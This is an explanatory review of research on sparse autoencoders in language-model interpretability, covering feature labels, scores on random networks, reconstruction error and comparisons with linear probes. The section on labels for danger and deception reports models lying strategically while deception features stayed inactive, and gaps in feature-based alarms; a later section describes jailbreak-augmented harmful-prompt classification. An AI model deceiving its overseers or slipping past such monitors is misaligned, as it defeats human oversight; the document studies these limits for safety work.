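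This matters if somebody wants to use features as alarms. One of Anthropic's most convincing features is active on errors in computer code. The researchers tested several narrower descriptions of it and found that it is active on division by zero as well as on misspelt variable names, but not on typos in English prose. AIZI liked this feature too, but he argued that shutting down a model whenever the feature was active would cause far too many false alarms, and that a higher threshold would miss real errors.

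One of AIZI's former co-authors agreed in the comments that top examples don't define a feature, but proposed weighting each activation by its strength. If a feature has 10 activations of strength 10 on the Golden Gate Bridge and 90 of strength 1 on other things, only 10% of its activations are on topic, but they make up 100/190, or 53%, of its total activity. AIZI also suggested an easy way to test sensitivity, which is to search a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plot how active the feature is each time.

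AIZI also questioned Anthropic's comparison of features with neurons. For 82% of the features Anthropic sampled, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The paper treated a correlation of 0.3 as weak, but AIZI found it remarkably high, since his simulation of unrelated random values never reached 0.02. The two views are compatible, because a correlation of 0.3 is far above chance but means that the neuron accounts for only 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in the feature. Inspecting neurons would therefore not have revealed the same features.

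In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, Burget (2024) found the Abraham Lincoln feature remarkably clean, but doubted that another could really be a Rwanda feature if it wasn't active on the word "Rwanda" at all. A Los Angeles feature puzzled him because, in phone numbers starting with the local area codes 323 or 213, it was more active on the later digits than on the codes themselves.

The Los Angeles pattern may be less odd than it looks, because a transformer reads from left to right and may not have enough context at "323" to recognise a phone number. Attention heads can carry the area code forward to later digits, where there is more evidence of a phone number. This could explain the pattern, though nobody in the thread tested it. A feature can be active on a token because of what came before it, which makes labels based on highlighted words less reliable in general.

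Burget called the features "leaky" because they activate on irrelevant text and activate surprisingly weakly on relevant text. He would trust only activations above roughly 0.3 to 0.4 on the scale of Anthropic's graphs, and most activations fall below that. Joseph Bloom, who also works on SAEs, replied that the model's own information might be messy, in which case the SAE would be measuring it correctly.

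Burget also highlighted a result that Anthropic had reported with little emphasis. In one experiment, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose ablation changed the output most. *Attribution*, which estimates each feature's effect on a particular prediction, found eight of the ten. This is consistent with Anthropic's remark that the largest activations matter most, since a feature may well have more effect when it is strongly active than when it is weakly active, even if a different, less active feature has a larger effect still. But a list of the most active features is a poor guide to why the model gave its answer, even if every label on the list is correct.

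### Labels for danger and deception

One LessWrong commenter was most worried about the label of a feature for an advanced AI that causes unintended harm or escapes control. The commenter looked at examples from across the feature's range, hoping that strong activations would be closely related to AI risk and weak ones only slightly. Some of the weakest examples were highly relevant, including a passage about machines programmed to destroy all technology except their own. The commenter admitted picking that example deliberately, but suspected that the feature's sensitivity was poor and concluded that the only reasonable threshold was zero.

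If AIZI is right that some weak activations are exactly what an alarm is meant to catch, the alarm needs a low threshold, whereas the earlier complaint, that weak activations are mostly off topic, would require a high one. Both complaints can be true of the same feature, and then no threshold works well.

A feature for a concept may also be inactive when the model itself does what the concept describes. Templeton and colleagues warned about this when they presented features for lying and power-seeking, because knowing about lies is different from telling them. *欺骗检测的透镜悖论* (2026), a Chinese-language blog post, describes a 2025 study by DeLeeuw and colleagues that fits the warning. According to the post, features with automatic labels for "deception" were rarely active while models lied strategically, and steering with more than 100 deception-related features failed to stop the lying. However,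 patterns across SAE features without labels did separate deceptive responses from others.

The blog post infers that a model's representation of deception differs from the human concept. A simpler explanation is that the labels come from texts that activate the features, and many of these texts probably discuss or describe deception. A feature for the topic of lying could have high specificity and still be inactive when a model tells a lie without mentioning lying. Under either explanation, searching a list of labels for "deception" is an unreliable way to build a lie detector.

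### Features from networks that have learned nothing

If a high score means that an SAE has found concepts a model learned, SAEs trained on a model that has learned nothing should get low scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in a paper first called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

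- the normal trained model;
- a model whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, except for the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output;
- a model in which they had randomized those vectors too;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token appears, so that even two copies of the same word look unrelated.

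Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text, with 32 features active at a time. They scored 100 random features from each SAE by fuzzing, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write the descriptions and make the predictions. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

Across model sizes and layers, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, and both scored far above the control. The revised paper also reports scores for randomly chosen features of the largest model. The table shows their averages for four of the versions, each over eight features. *Token entropy* is zero if a feature is active on only one token of the vocabulary, and rises as its activity spreads over more tokens.

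| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random, token vectors kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random, including token vectors | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The result spread quickly on social media, where people compared it to a brain-imaging study that had seemed to find activity in a dead salmon. A LessWrong user asked how seriously to take it in a thread titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* In the most detailed reply, a commenter argued that the random networks scored well because of single-token features. If a feature is active only on the word "tasks", a language model can easily describe it and predict almost perfectly when it will be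 active. The commenter had looked at the paper's examples from random networks and found only features of this kind.

The reply also pointed out that Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-token features. They couldn't make sense of the other features and concluded that training gives a model's activations richer structure than the text alone would.

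The revised paper supports this explanation. In layers 16 to 28, all 16 features from the two random networks in the table have a token entropy below 0.16, while all eight from the trained model are above 0.4. One of the random features is active only on the ampersand and scores a perfect 1.000. In the random networks, features that are active on more tokens tend to score worse. Only the trained model has features that are active on many tokens and still score well, such as one for numbers in addresses and formal documents, with an entropy of 0.414 and a score of 0.957.

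Randomizing the weights leaves single-token features in place because a given word still enters the network as the same vector every time, even if that vector is random, and the residual stream carries it up through the layers. The control removes this regularity, and its scores fall to chance. Heap and colleagues also considered whether random networks make activations look sparser than the input. They found some support for this in small artificial networks, but left open how much it contributes in transformers.

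So the reply is right about the cause, but the score is still misleading. In the later layers shown in the table, the random networks score higher than the trained one because the trained model's features have become more abstract and harder to describe. A researcher who chose between SAEs by average score would prefer the ones trained on random networks for those layers.

Some individual labels are also strange. In layer 28 of the trained model, a feature is active on parts of the name "Procter" in five passages about Procter & Gamble. Its automatic description is "Short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", and its score is 0.713. A person would probably have written a better description, and the feature would then have scored higher. In a fully random network, the printed examples for one feature all contain the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir".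 Its label is "Polite expressions of gratitude", and its score is 0.946. The feature may also be active on tokens that the examples don't include, but nobody could guess its behaviour from that label.

Some faults in an SAE do lower its scores. When Heap and colleagues trained SAEs for the 1-billion-parameter model on only a million tokens, scores dropped sharply in the later layers. But very small SAEs, which reconstructed the activations much less accurately, scored about the same as the normal ones.

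The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 under a new title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The new title places the fault in the measurements instead of the SAEs, much as the forum reply had done. In the revised text, the authors say they are not claiming that SAEs capture nothing specific to trained models. They recommend comparing SAEs with random networks, and treat token entropy as a first attempt at measuring what the usual scores miss.

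### Scores with better baselines, or without descriptions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested a different baseline in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They kept the language model intact and randomized part of the SAE, fixing either the directions of its features or the pattern of when they are active. These partly randomized SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. The single-token explanation may apply here too, but this comparison is harder to dismiss than the one with random networks because the activations come from a trained model. Most of a typical interpretability score evidently doesn't depend on the SAE having learned the right directions.

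Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the scoring procedure in four ways, using four metrics and two language models. They found that the scores don't reliably reflect stable properties of the features, and that procedural choices account for most of the variation. If one SAE scores 0.80 in one paper and another SAE scores 0.85 in a different paper, the difference may come from the language model that wrote the descriptions.

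*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, counts a feature as interpretable if a person can distinguish texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if no one can describe the difference. The Procter & Gamble feature would no longer lose points for a clumsy label. But a feature that is active only on ampersands would also pass easily, even if it came from a random network, so this test needs the same baselines as tests that use descriptions.

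## What sparse autoencoders miss

Labels and interpretability scores describe only the features an SAE has learned, so every label could be accurate even if the SAE leaves out much of what the model represents. Two forum posts from March 2024 measured such omissions. One checked whether an SAE has features for concepts that probes had already found in the same model. The other replaced a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

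### Nine of 180 board features

Robert Huben, who wrote the comments on *Scaling Monosemanticity* as Robert AIZI, tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Othello-GPT. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model, but linear probes had shown that Othello-GPT represents each square as empty, mine or theirs, which gives 64 × 3 = 192 properties for an SAE to find.

Huben trained his own copy of the model, linear probes for the 192 properties, and an SAE with 1,024 features on the residual stream after layer 6. He measured how well each feature predicts each property by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the feature is more active in a random position with the property than in a random position without it. Random guessing gives 0.5.

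The probes exceeded 0.9 for 180 of the 192 properties, all except the 12 that concern the four central squares, which start with discs on them. Huben therefore used 0.9 as his threshold, though he called the choice partly arbitrary. The SAE had features above that threshold for only 9 of the 180 properties.

All nine were for empty squares. Detecting an empty square only requires checking whether anyone has played there, while telling "mine" from "theirs" usually requires tracking flips. Corners are an exception because discs there can't be flipped, and the best feature for a disc's owner was for a corner, with an AUROC of 0.86. The best elsewhere was 0.83. When Huben trained ten SAEs with different random seeds, they again favoured the corners and the squares around the centre.

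Commenters pointed out several weaknesses in the experiment. Huben had trained his Othello model on 640,000 games instead of 20 million, and 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01% for the original. His probes had an error rate of 10%, while Hazineh and colleagues had reached 0.5%. His SAE had *tied weights*, so it used the same vectors to read and rebuild the activations, and one commenter suspected that this made the SAE worse. Another thought the SAE needed 10 or even 100 times as much training data.

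Huben tried some of the suggestions. Untying the weights helped slightly and moving to earlier layers helped more. He revised the result from 9 to 33 of 180, which is still less than a fifth. The SAEs still found almost nothing for the ring of squares just inside the edge.

The weak Othello model probably wasn't the main cause. A team in a training programme under Nanda had already trained SAEs of several sizes on layer 6 of the original model, and replied that their results, which they hadn't written up, were extremely similar. Another commenter who used the original model also found few features for single squares in later layers, but more in the middle layers. The later features tended to describe several neighbouring squares at once.

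### Single squares and combinations of squares

Joseph Bloom objected that "you don't get to pick the ontology", meaning that researchers can't decide which concepts a model uses. A probe can read many properties from the activations, and an SAE need not have a feature for each. He thought that nobody understood Othello-GPT well enough to say the SAE had failed, and that Huben's summary claimed too much. Huben reworded the summary but defended the experiment. He wanted to show that even when a model represents concepts people understand, an SAE can find many interpretable features without matching those concepts.

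Bloom's objection is weaker for the Othello board than for most concepts, because edits along the "mine" and "theirs" directions change the model's moves, and Singh and colleagues found no second linear representation of the board. But a sparse autoencoder need not learn separate features for each square, because the sparsity penalty favours features for combinations of squares.

Suppose the model adds a unit vector a to the residual stream when square A is mine, and a perpendicular unit vector b when square B is mine. If both are mine, the stream contains a + b. Separate features for A and B would each have a strength of 1, giving a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature with the direction (a + b)/√2 and a strength of √2 gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training can therefore favour three features, for "only A", "only B" and "both", over one for each square.

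If B is mine in half of the positions where A is, the "only A" feature is active in half of A's positions. As a detector for A, it has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67, and the "both" feature has the same scores. Neither detects A well, but A is mine exactly when one of them is active, so the SAE hasn't lost the information. Huben had found a feature that fits this pattern. It was most active when F2 to F6 were all white, and partly active when E2 to E6 were.

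*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that separates these possibilities. *Coverage* takes the best single feature for each property and averages their F1 scores. *Board reconstruction* first labels each feature with every property that is present at least 95% of the time when the feature is active. It then predicts the whole board from the labels of all the active features and scores that prediction by F1. In the example with A and B, coverage of A would be 0.67 and reconstruction would be perfect.

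They trained more than 500 SAEs on the original Othello model and as many on a similar model that predicts chess moves. The table gives the best scores.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

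Combinations of features may therefore have captured much of what Huben's SAE seemed to miss. These scores also distinguish trained networks from random ones, which the usual interpretability scores failed to do in Heap and colleagues' experiments. The benchmark is stricter than Huben's test in one respect, because it ignores empty squares, the only squares for which his first SAE had good features.

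The Othello coverage figure may be too low. Cao and colleagues, who used the same benchmark in 2026, noticed that it divides the total score by 192 properties, even though the 64 properties for empty squares add nothing to the total. This limits any SAE's score to 128/192, or 0.667. If the published 0.52 was calculated this way, the correct figure is 0.78. The probes' score of 0.99 is above 0.667, so it must have been calculated differently.

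Reconstruction depends heavily on the type of SAE. Cao and colleagues tested eight types at roughly equal sparsity and got scores from 0.464 to 0.938. An earlier forum post used Huben's model and code to compare ways of making features sparse. The standard penalty gave 29 features that passed Huben's threshold, and training without a penalty gave one. The best method kept the 70 most active features and shrank the rest close to zero. It gave 45, so better training evidently helps, but that is still only a quarter of 180.

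The board reconstruction score also relies on information that researchers lack for language models. Karvonen and colleagues could label the features because they knew the true board in every training position. Someone who didn't know that Othello has a board would have to work out from the features alone which ones to combine. The list of properties also includes only what the researchers thought of. In the chess model, they came across features for a rook threatening a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. A list of squares and pieces would have left those features out.

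Bloom's objection doesn't apply to artificial data, because the researchers choose the true features themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four types of SAE on such data. In the simplest test, three explained about 67% of the variance, which would normally pass for a fairly good reconstruction, but they found almost none of the true features (one found 3 of 3,200). The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active, found 99.9%. In a harder test, TopK found 43% and the others found 7 to 9%. According to the paper, SAEs miss features because minimising reconstruction error favours the most frequent ones.

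*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs generally can't recover the true features when several features share the same dimensions. In one example, three features have true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the SAE gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the third feature disappears and the weakest appears strongest.

### Whether SAE errors are worse than random errors

An SAE can also lose information altogether. Its reconstruction of an activation vector is never exact, and in the other post from March 2024, *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Wes Gurnee tested how much the errors affect the predictions of GPT-2 small, using SAEs that Bloom had released. He replaced each activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction and recorded the effect on the predictions, then did the same with a random vector at the same distance from the original. The two effects would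 be about equal if only the size of the error mattered.

He measured the effect by the loss and by the *KL divergence*,

KL = Σ P(token) × ln[P(token) / Q(token)],

where P is the probability that the intact model gives a token, Q is the probability after the change, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss depends only on the token that actually comes next. If both versions of the model give that token a probability of 20% but disagree about every other token, the loss is the same, while the KL divergence is above zero.

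Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors, depending on the layer, and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much. Shortening the original vectors to the length of their reconstructions had almost no effect, so the reconstructions' tendency to be shorter doesn't explain the gap. The gap remained when Gurnee changed the vector at only one token. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the KL ratio was lower, from 0.9 to 1.7.

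One commenter doubted that an SAE should preserve all of the model's probabilities, since some differences may be noise that doesn't need explaining. Redwood's researchers had similarly defended causal scrubbing's use of correct answers. Another commenter tried a partial replication on the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, using random vectors at the same angle to the original instead of the same distance. In GPT-2's first attention layer, the random vectors did much more damage than the SAE. The commenter thought both results were correct, because the angle in that test was large. SAEs might do better than random vectors when errors are large and worse when they are small.

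Gurnee offered several explanations, and the first was that his comparison might be unfair. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but the model uses only 500 of them. A random error spreads over all 1,000, so on average half of its squared length falls in dimensions the model doesn't use. A random error of length 1 then has about the same effect as an error of length √0.5, or about 0.71, that lies entirely in the dimensions the model uses. An SAE's error probably lies mostly in those 500 dimensions, because the SAE learned from real activations.

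Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this explanation in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They confirmed Gurnee's measurements, then replaced his random vectors with more realistic ones. Each was the difference between two other activations, either real or randomly generated with realistic statistics, scaled to the length of the SAE's error. If activations are sums of feature directions, so are these differences. Using these vectors mostly closed the gap. At layer 6, the SAE errors did about as much damage as the realistic vectors, although the results varied between layers.

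An earlier attempt at a realistic baseline moved each activation towards another activation. Lee and Heimersheim showed that this also subtracts part of the original activation, which does extra damage and makes SAE errors look better than they should. Their own baseline avoids this problem.

Gurnee's numbers held up, but "pathological" was too strong a word for SAE errors, which are about as harmful as one would expect from errors of that size in directions the model uses. They still matter, since realistic errors change the model's output considerably.

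SAEs also seem to miss something about how features fit together. Real activations in GPT-2 sit on plateaus, where small changes barely affect the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations by adding up SAE features. Choosing features with realistic statistics made these activations more like real ones, but they still had no plateaus. A list of active features and their strengths apparently leaves out something that the model responds to.

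### What a score of 91 per cent can hide

Published SAEs often score above 90% on loss recovered, which seems hard to reconcile with serious damage. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argued on LessWrong that the scores give a false sense of scale. In an example from that thread, a model has a loss of 2, inserting the SAE raises it to 3, and setting the whole residual stream to zero raises it to 13. The SAE recovers

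(13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 91%.

The percentage is high because the zero-ablated model is so bad. Its loss of 13 is worse than the loss from giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 the same probability, which is ln 50,000, or 10.8. Redwood's shuffled baseline for the parenthesis checker had the same fault.

An increase in loss from 2 to 3 is large for a language model. It lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token from e⁻², or 13.5%, to e⁻³, or 5.0%. Each further reduction in loss takes much more training than the last, so Bushnaq considers a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 far worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

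He proposed converting the loss into the amount of computation needed to train an ordinary model that performs equally well. By his estimate, inserting one of the best available SAEs at a single layer usually leaves a model no better than one trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. The best result he knew of was about a tenth, for OpenAI's SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4. Another researcher agreed that loss recovered gives misleadingly large numbers, but warned that reliable curves for the conversion are hard to obtain.

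Bloom's release of SAEs for GPT-2 small prompted a similar exchange. The model's loss was about 3.3 and stayed below 3.6 with any one of the SAEs inserted, which Bloom called "pretty good" in the announcement. A commenter replied that a loss increase of 0.3 is roughly the gap between the Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters. The comparison is rough because the two model families use different tokens and their losses were measured on different text. Bloom accepted the point and suggested saying instead that the scores were good compared with earlier ones. Studying a circuit of features requires inserting SAEs at several layers, and their errors may add up.

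Another commenter asked whether this matters for someone who only wants to explain a narrow task, steer a model or detect lies. Someone replied that an SAE which performs badly on general text may not have found the variables the model uses. On a narrow enough set of inputs, almost any decomposition gives a perfect reconstruction, but an explanation built on it may fail on new prompts. The person replying assumed that a model handles many tasks with a smaller set of general algorithms. The commenter who had asked thought it just as plausible that large models combine huge numbers of simple heuristics, in which case narrow explanations might be all there is to find.

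A small experiment in the same thread suggests that an SAE reconstruction may keep broad distinctions but lose finer ones. An attention head in the original model attended to "Mary" and not to "John", and the three most active SAE features were enough to preserve this behavior. When "Martha" replaced "John", the head needed more features to pick out "Mary". Tests on easy prompts wouldn't reveal such a loss.

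Replacing the features with their written descriptions loses still more. In EleutherAI's *Generating text using NL to simulate activations*, a language model used the descriptions to predict which features were active. It correctly recognised 90% of the inactive features, but coherent text would have required about 99.9%. Nearly all the features in a 16,000-feature SAE are inactive at any moment, so 90% accuracy would wrongly activate about 1,600 of them, compared with about 16 at 99.9%.

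### What the error contains

If an SAE's error were only noise, researchers could treat it as a limit on precision. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that it has a lot of structure. They looked for a matrix B that best predicts the error from the original activation vector x, and wrote

x − SAE(x) = Bx + n,

where n is the part that no linear function of x can predict. If the model represents some feature as a direction and the SAE lacks it, that direction should appear in Bx. Across SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and Llama 3.1 8B, Bx accounted for 15 to 72% of the error's variance, often about half.

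In the middle layers of Gemma 2, larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with the same sparsity had a smaller linear error, but their nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. If that trend continues, making SAEs larger will never remove the nonlinear error. In other layers, the nonlinear error shrank somewhat. Larger SAEs also had their largest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

The two parts of the error differ in kind. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for n left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. But n, like the linear part, raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size. A slower algorithm for choosing the active features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left n almost unchanged.

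Some of the linear error comes from training one SAE to cover every kind of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone. Their errors on that text were smaller than those of general-purpose SAEs, and a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. This supports the idea that the linear error consists largely of features that an SAE could learn with enough capacity.

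Other information may be too spread out for any sparse code. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that an SAE with perpendicular features easily keeps a cue that lies along one of them. If the information is spread evenly over k features and only K can be active, the SAE captures at most a fraction of about

K × ln k / k.

With K = 50 and k = 4,000, that is about 10%. Gurnee had suspected something similar in GPT-2, where describing a token's position in the text takes about 20 dimensions before the SAE represents anything about the words.

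Circuit studies usually avoid the damage from an SAE's reconstruction error by adding the error back. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserted an SAE after each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and added the error from the original run at every layer, so the altered model gave exactly the same outputs as the original. But the SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22, so in some layers the error carried more of the variance than the features did. A circuit drawn only from features can therefore look complete even though the model's outputs still depend on the unexplained error.

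*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, removed the errors from such a circuit in Gemma 2 2B. The task was to make a verb agree with a subject on the other side of a relative clause, as in "The keys that the guard holds are". The model could no longer do the task without the errors, but restoring the normal values of a small group of features in later layers fully repaired its performance. The post suggests that the errors contain intermediate results that the model uses to compute those later features.

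A commenter proposed a simpler explanation, that the errors might contain no useful information and merely keep the activations close to normal so that later layers work properly. The post's author replied that copying the errors from a prompt with the other verb form made the model favour that form, which shouldn't happen if the errors carry no information about the prompt. The commenter agreed that this weakened the simpler explanation but thought both effects could be present. Repeating the experiment separately with Bx and n might show how much each contributes, but neither person reported doing this.

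### Smaller errors and the right features

Newer SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately. One fault of the original design is *shrinkage*, which follows directly from the penalty. If a feature has a unit direction and a true strength of a, training minimises

(a − f)² + λf,

and the minimum is at f = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.4, the SAE gives the feature a strength of 0.8. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced this bias by separating the decision whether a feature is active from the estimate of how strong it is. Their SAEs gave better reconstructions for the same sparsity. In a more recent comparison, *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a design that had a lower reconstruction error than 47 of 51 existing SAEs for Pythia-160M at matched sparsity, and a higher error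 than only one.

These improvements address lost information, but a smaller error doesn't guarantee better features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the extreme case in which every activation is a multiple of one unit vector, x = av. The obvious SAE has v as a feature. Another has the two features

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u,

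where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. If both have a strength of a/(2 cos θ), their components along u cancel and the sum is exactly av. This works for any angle θ between 0° and 90°, so infinitely many SAEs have zero error.

At θ = 80°, each feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with v. Removing both features leaves a squared error of a², but removing just one leaves 8.3a², because nothing cancels the remaining feature's component along u. Someone who ablated the features one at a time would conclude that each was extremely important, although the model has neither. The original sparsity penalty would rule this solution out, since the two strengths add up to 5.8a instead of a. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active features, so its training objective gives both solutions the same loss.

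## Whether autoencoder features beat simpler methods

An SAE with some wrong labels and a sizeable reconstruction error could still be useful if it let researchers do something better than they could without it. In May 2024 the AI researcher Stephen Casper argued on LessWrong that Anthropic hadn't shown that its SAEs did this. Ten months later, a team at Google DeepMind found that linear probes did better than SAEs on a safety task.

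### Ten predictions about "Scaling Monosemanticity"

On 5 May 2024, about two weeks before Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Casper listed ten things the paper might do and gave each a probability. He scored the paper on the day it appeared, in *EIS XIII* (2024). For each item with probability p, the paper gained 1 − p points if it did the thing and lost p points if it didn't. For example, he had given an 80% probability to a hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task. The paper contained one, so it gained 0.20 points, whereas it would have lost 0.80 without one.

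| What the paper might do | Probability | Done | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether features look coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Change the model's behaviour through hand-picked features | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tune the model through SAE features and beat standard methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
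| Show that inserting an SAE removes abilities absent from its training data | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Find and fix a fault absent from that data | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Detect unusual inputs without examples of them | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| Train the model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
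| Make arbitrary edits that nobody chose to suit the SAE | 5% | No | −0.05 |

The total is −0.74, which is the number of things the paper did (3) minus the number expected from Casper's probabilities (3.74). If the ten outcomes were independent, the paper had a 33% chance of doing none of the last seven, so the score is weak evidence that it fell short of a reasonable forecast. Casper noted that everything he had rated above 50% happened and nothing he had rated below 50% did.

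Casper's main argument, which doesn't depend on the score, is that earlier papers had already done the first three things and that none of the three shows SAEs are competitive with other techniques. He called demonstrations like the one with the Golden Gate Bridge feature "streetlight" edits, after the joke about the man who looks for his keys where the light is best. He wanted researchers to make a list of edits fixed in advance, using an SAE, and compare the results with fine-tuning and other editing methods. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE needs a lot of computation before anyone can make the first edit, but he still thought one was necessary.

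Casper also suspected Anthropic of "safety washing", or presenting research as safety work for publicity. He linked this publicity to a policy memo in which the venture capital firm a16z said recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. Commenters replied that Anthropic had been clear about how much remained unsolved and that the false statement was a16z's own. Casper called these points "basically fair", but still thought sweeping claims in Anthropic's papers contributed to the misunderstanding.

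Chris Leong defended the paper in the comments, arguing that scaling was worth testing in itself. SAEs might have worked worse on a large model, or better if larger models pack their concepts less tightly. He added that independent researchers could run the missing comparisons but not the scaling experiment. Another commenter, Zack M. Davis, asked why steering a model with SAE features didn't count as a practical task. Casper answered that it did, which was why he had given the paper credit for the third prediction, but that the paper didn't compare it with the many other ways to change a model's behaviour. Aaron Scher suggested a simple test Anthropic could have run, forcing the sycophancy feature up or down to see whether the model's score on a sycophancy benchmark changed.

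In the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, users bet on whether researchers would achieve eight of the ten by late May 2025 in a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved to "no", but this is weak evidence against SAEs because a "yes" required five of the seven harder items within a year. The comparisons researchers have run on open models are more informative.

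### DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already be useful for something. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

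The training set combined harmful requests with ordinary ones. The team added *jailbreaks*, text meant to stop a model from refusing, to some of the harmful requests. It also turned some harmful requests into innocent tasks, for example by asking only how many words they contained. To test the classifiers on unfamiliar data, the team used different datasets, two jailbreaks that weren't in the training set, and new innocent tasks such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

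The team expected a linear probe to do better than an SAE on familiar data, because the probe learns from the labels and the SAE doesn't. They hoped the SAE would do better on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can use every dimension of the activations, so it can pick up many accidental differences between the two groups of prompts. A classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should pick up fewer of them.

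The linear probe generalized better than the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Its AUROC was 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit the training set. A classifier using about 20 features did fit it and was nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat transcripts closed only about half of that gap.

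Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions, which lets it use all the features at once. Using the reconstructions lowered the AUROC by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 when the SAE was trained further on chats. Without that extra training, the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in roughly 1 in 20 comparisons on unfamiliar prompts, instead of about 1 in 1,000.

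The team offered several explanations and suspected that more than one was true. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses. The SAE may lack some of the relevant directions or represent them badly. It may also have features for the accidental differences, in which case restricting the classifier to a few features does not exclude them. Smith and colleagues said they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

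The SAE also helped the linear probe it was being compared with. While looking for the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the team found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, and all the harmful requests were instructions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Without the SAE, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

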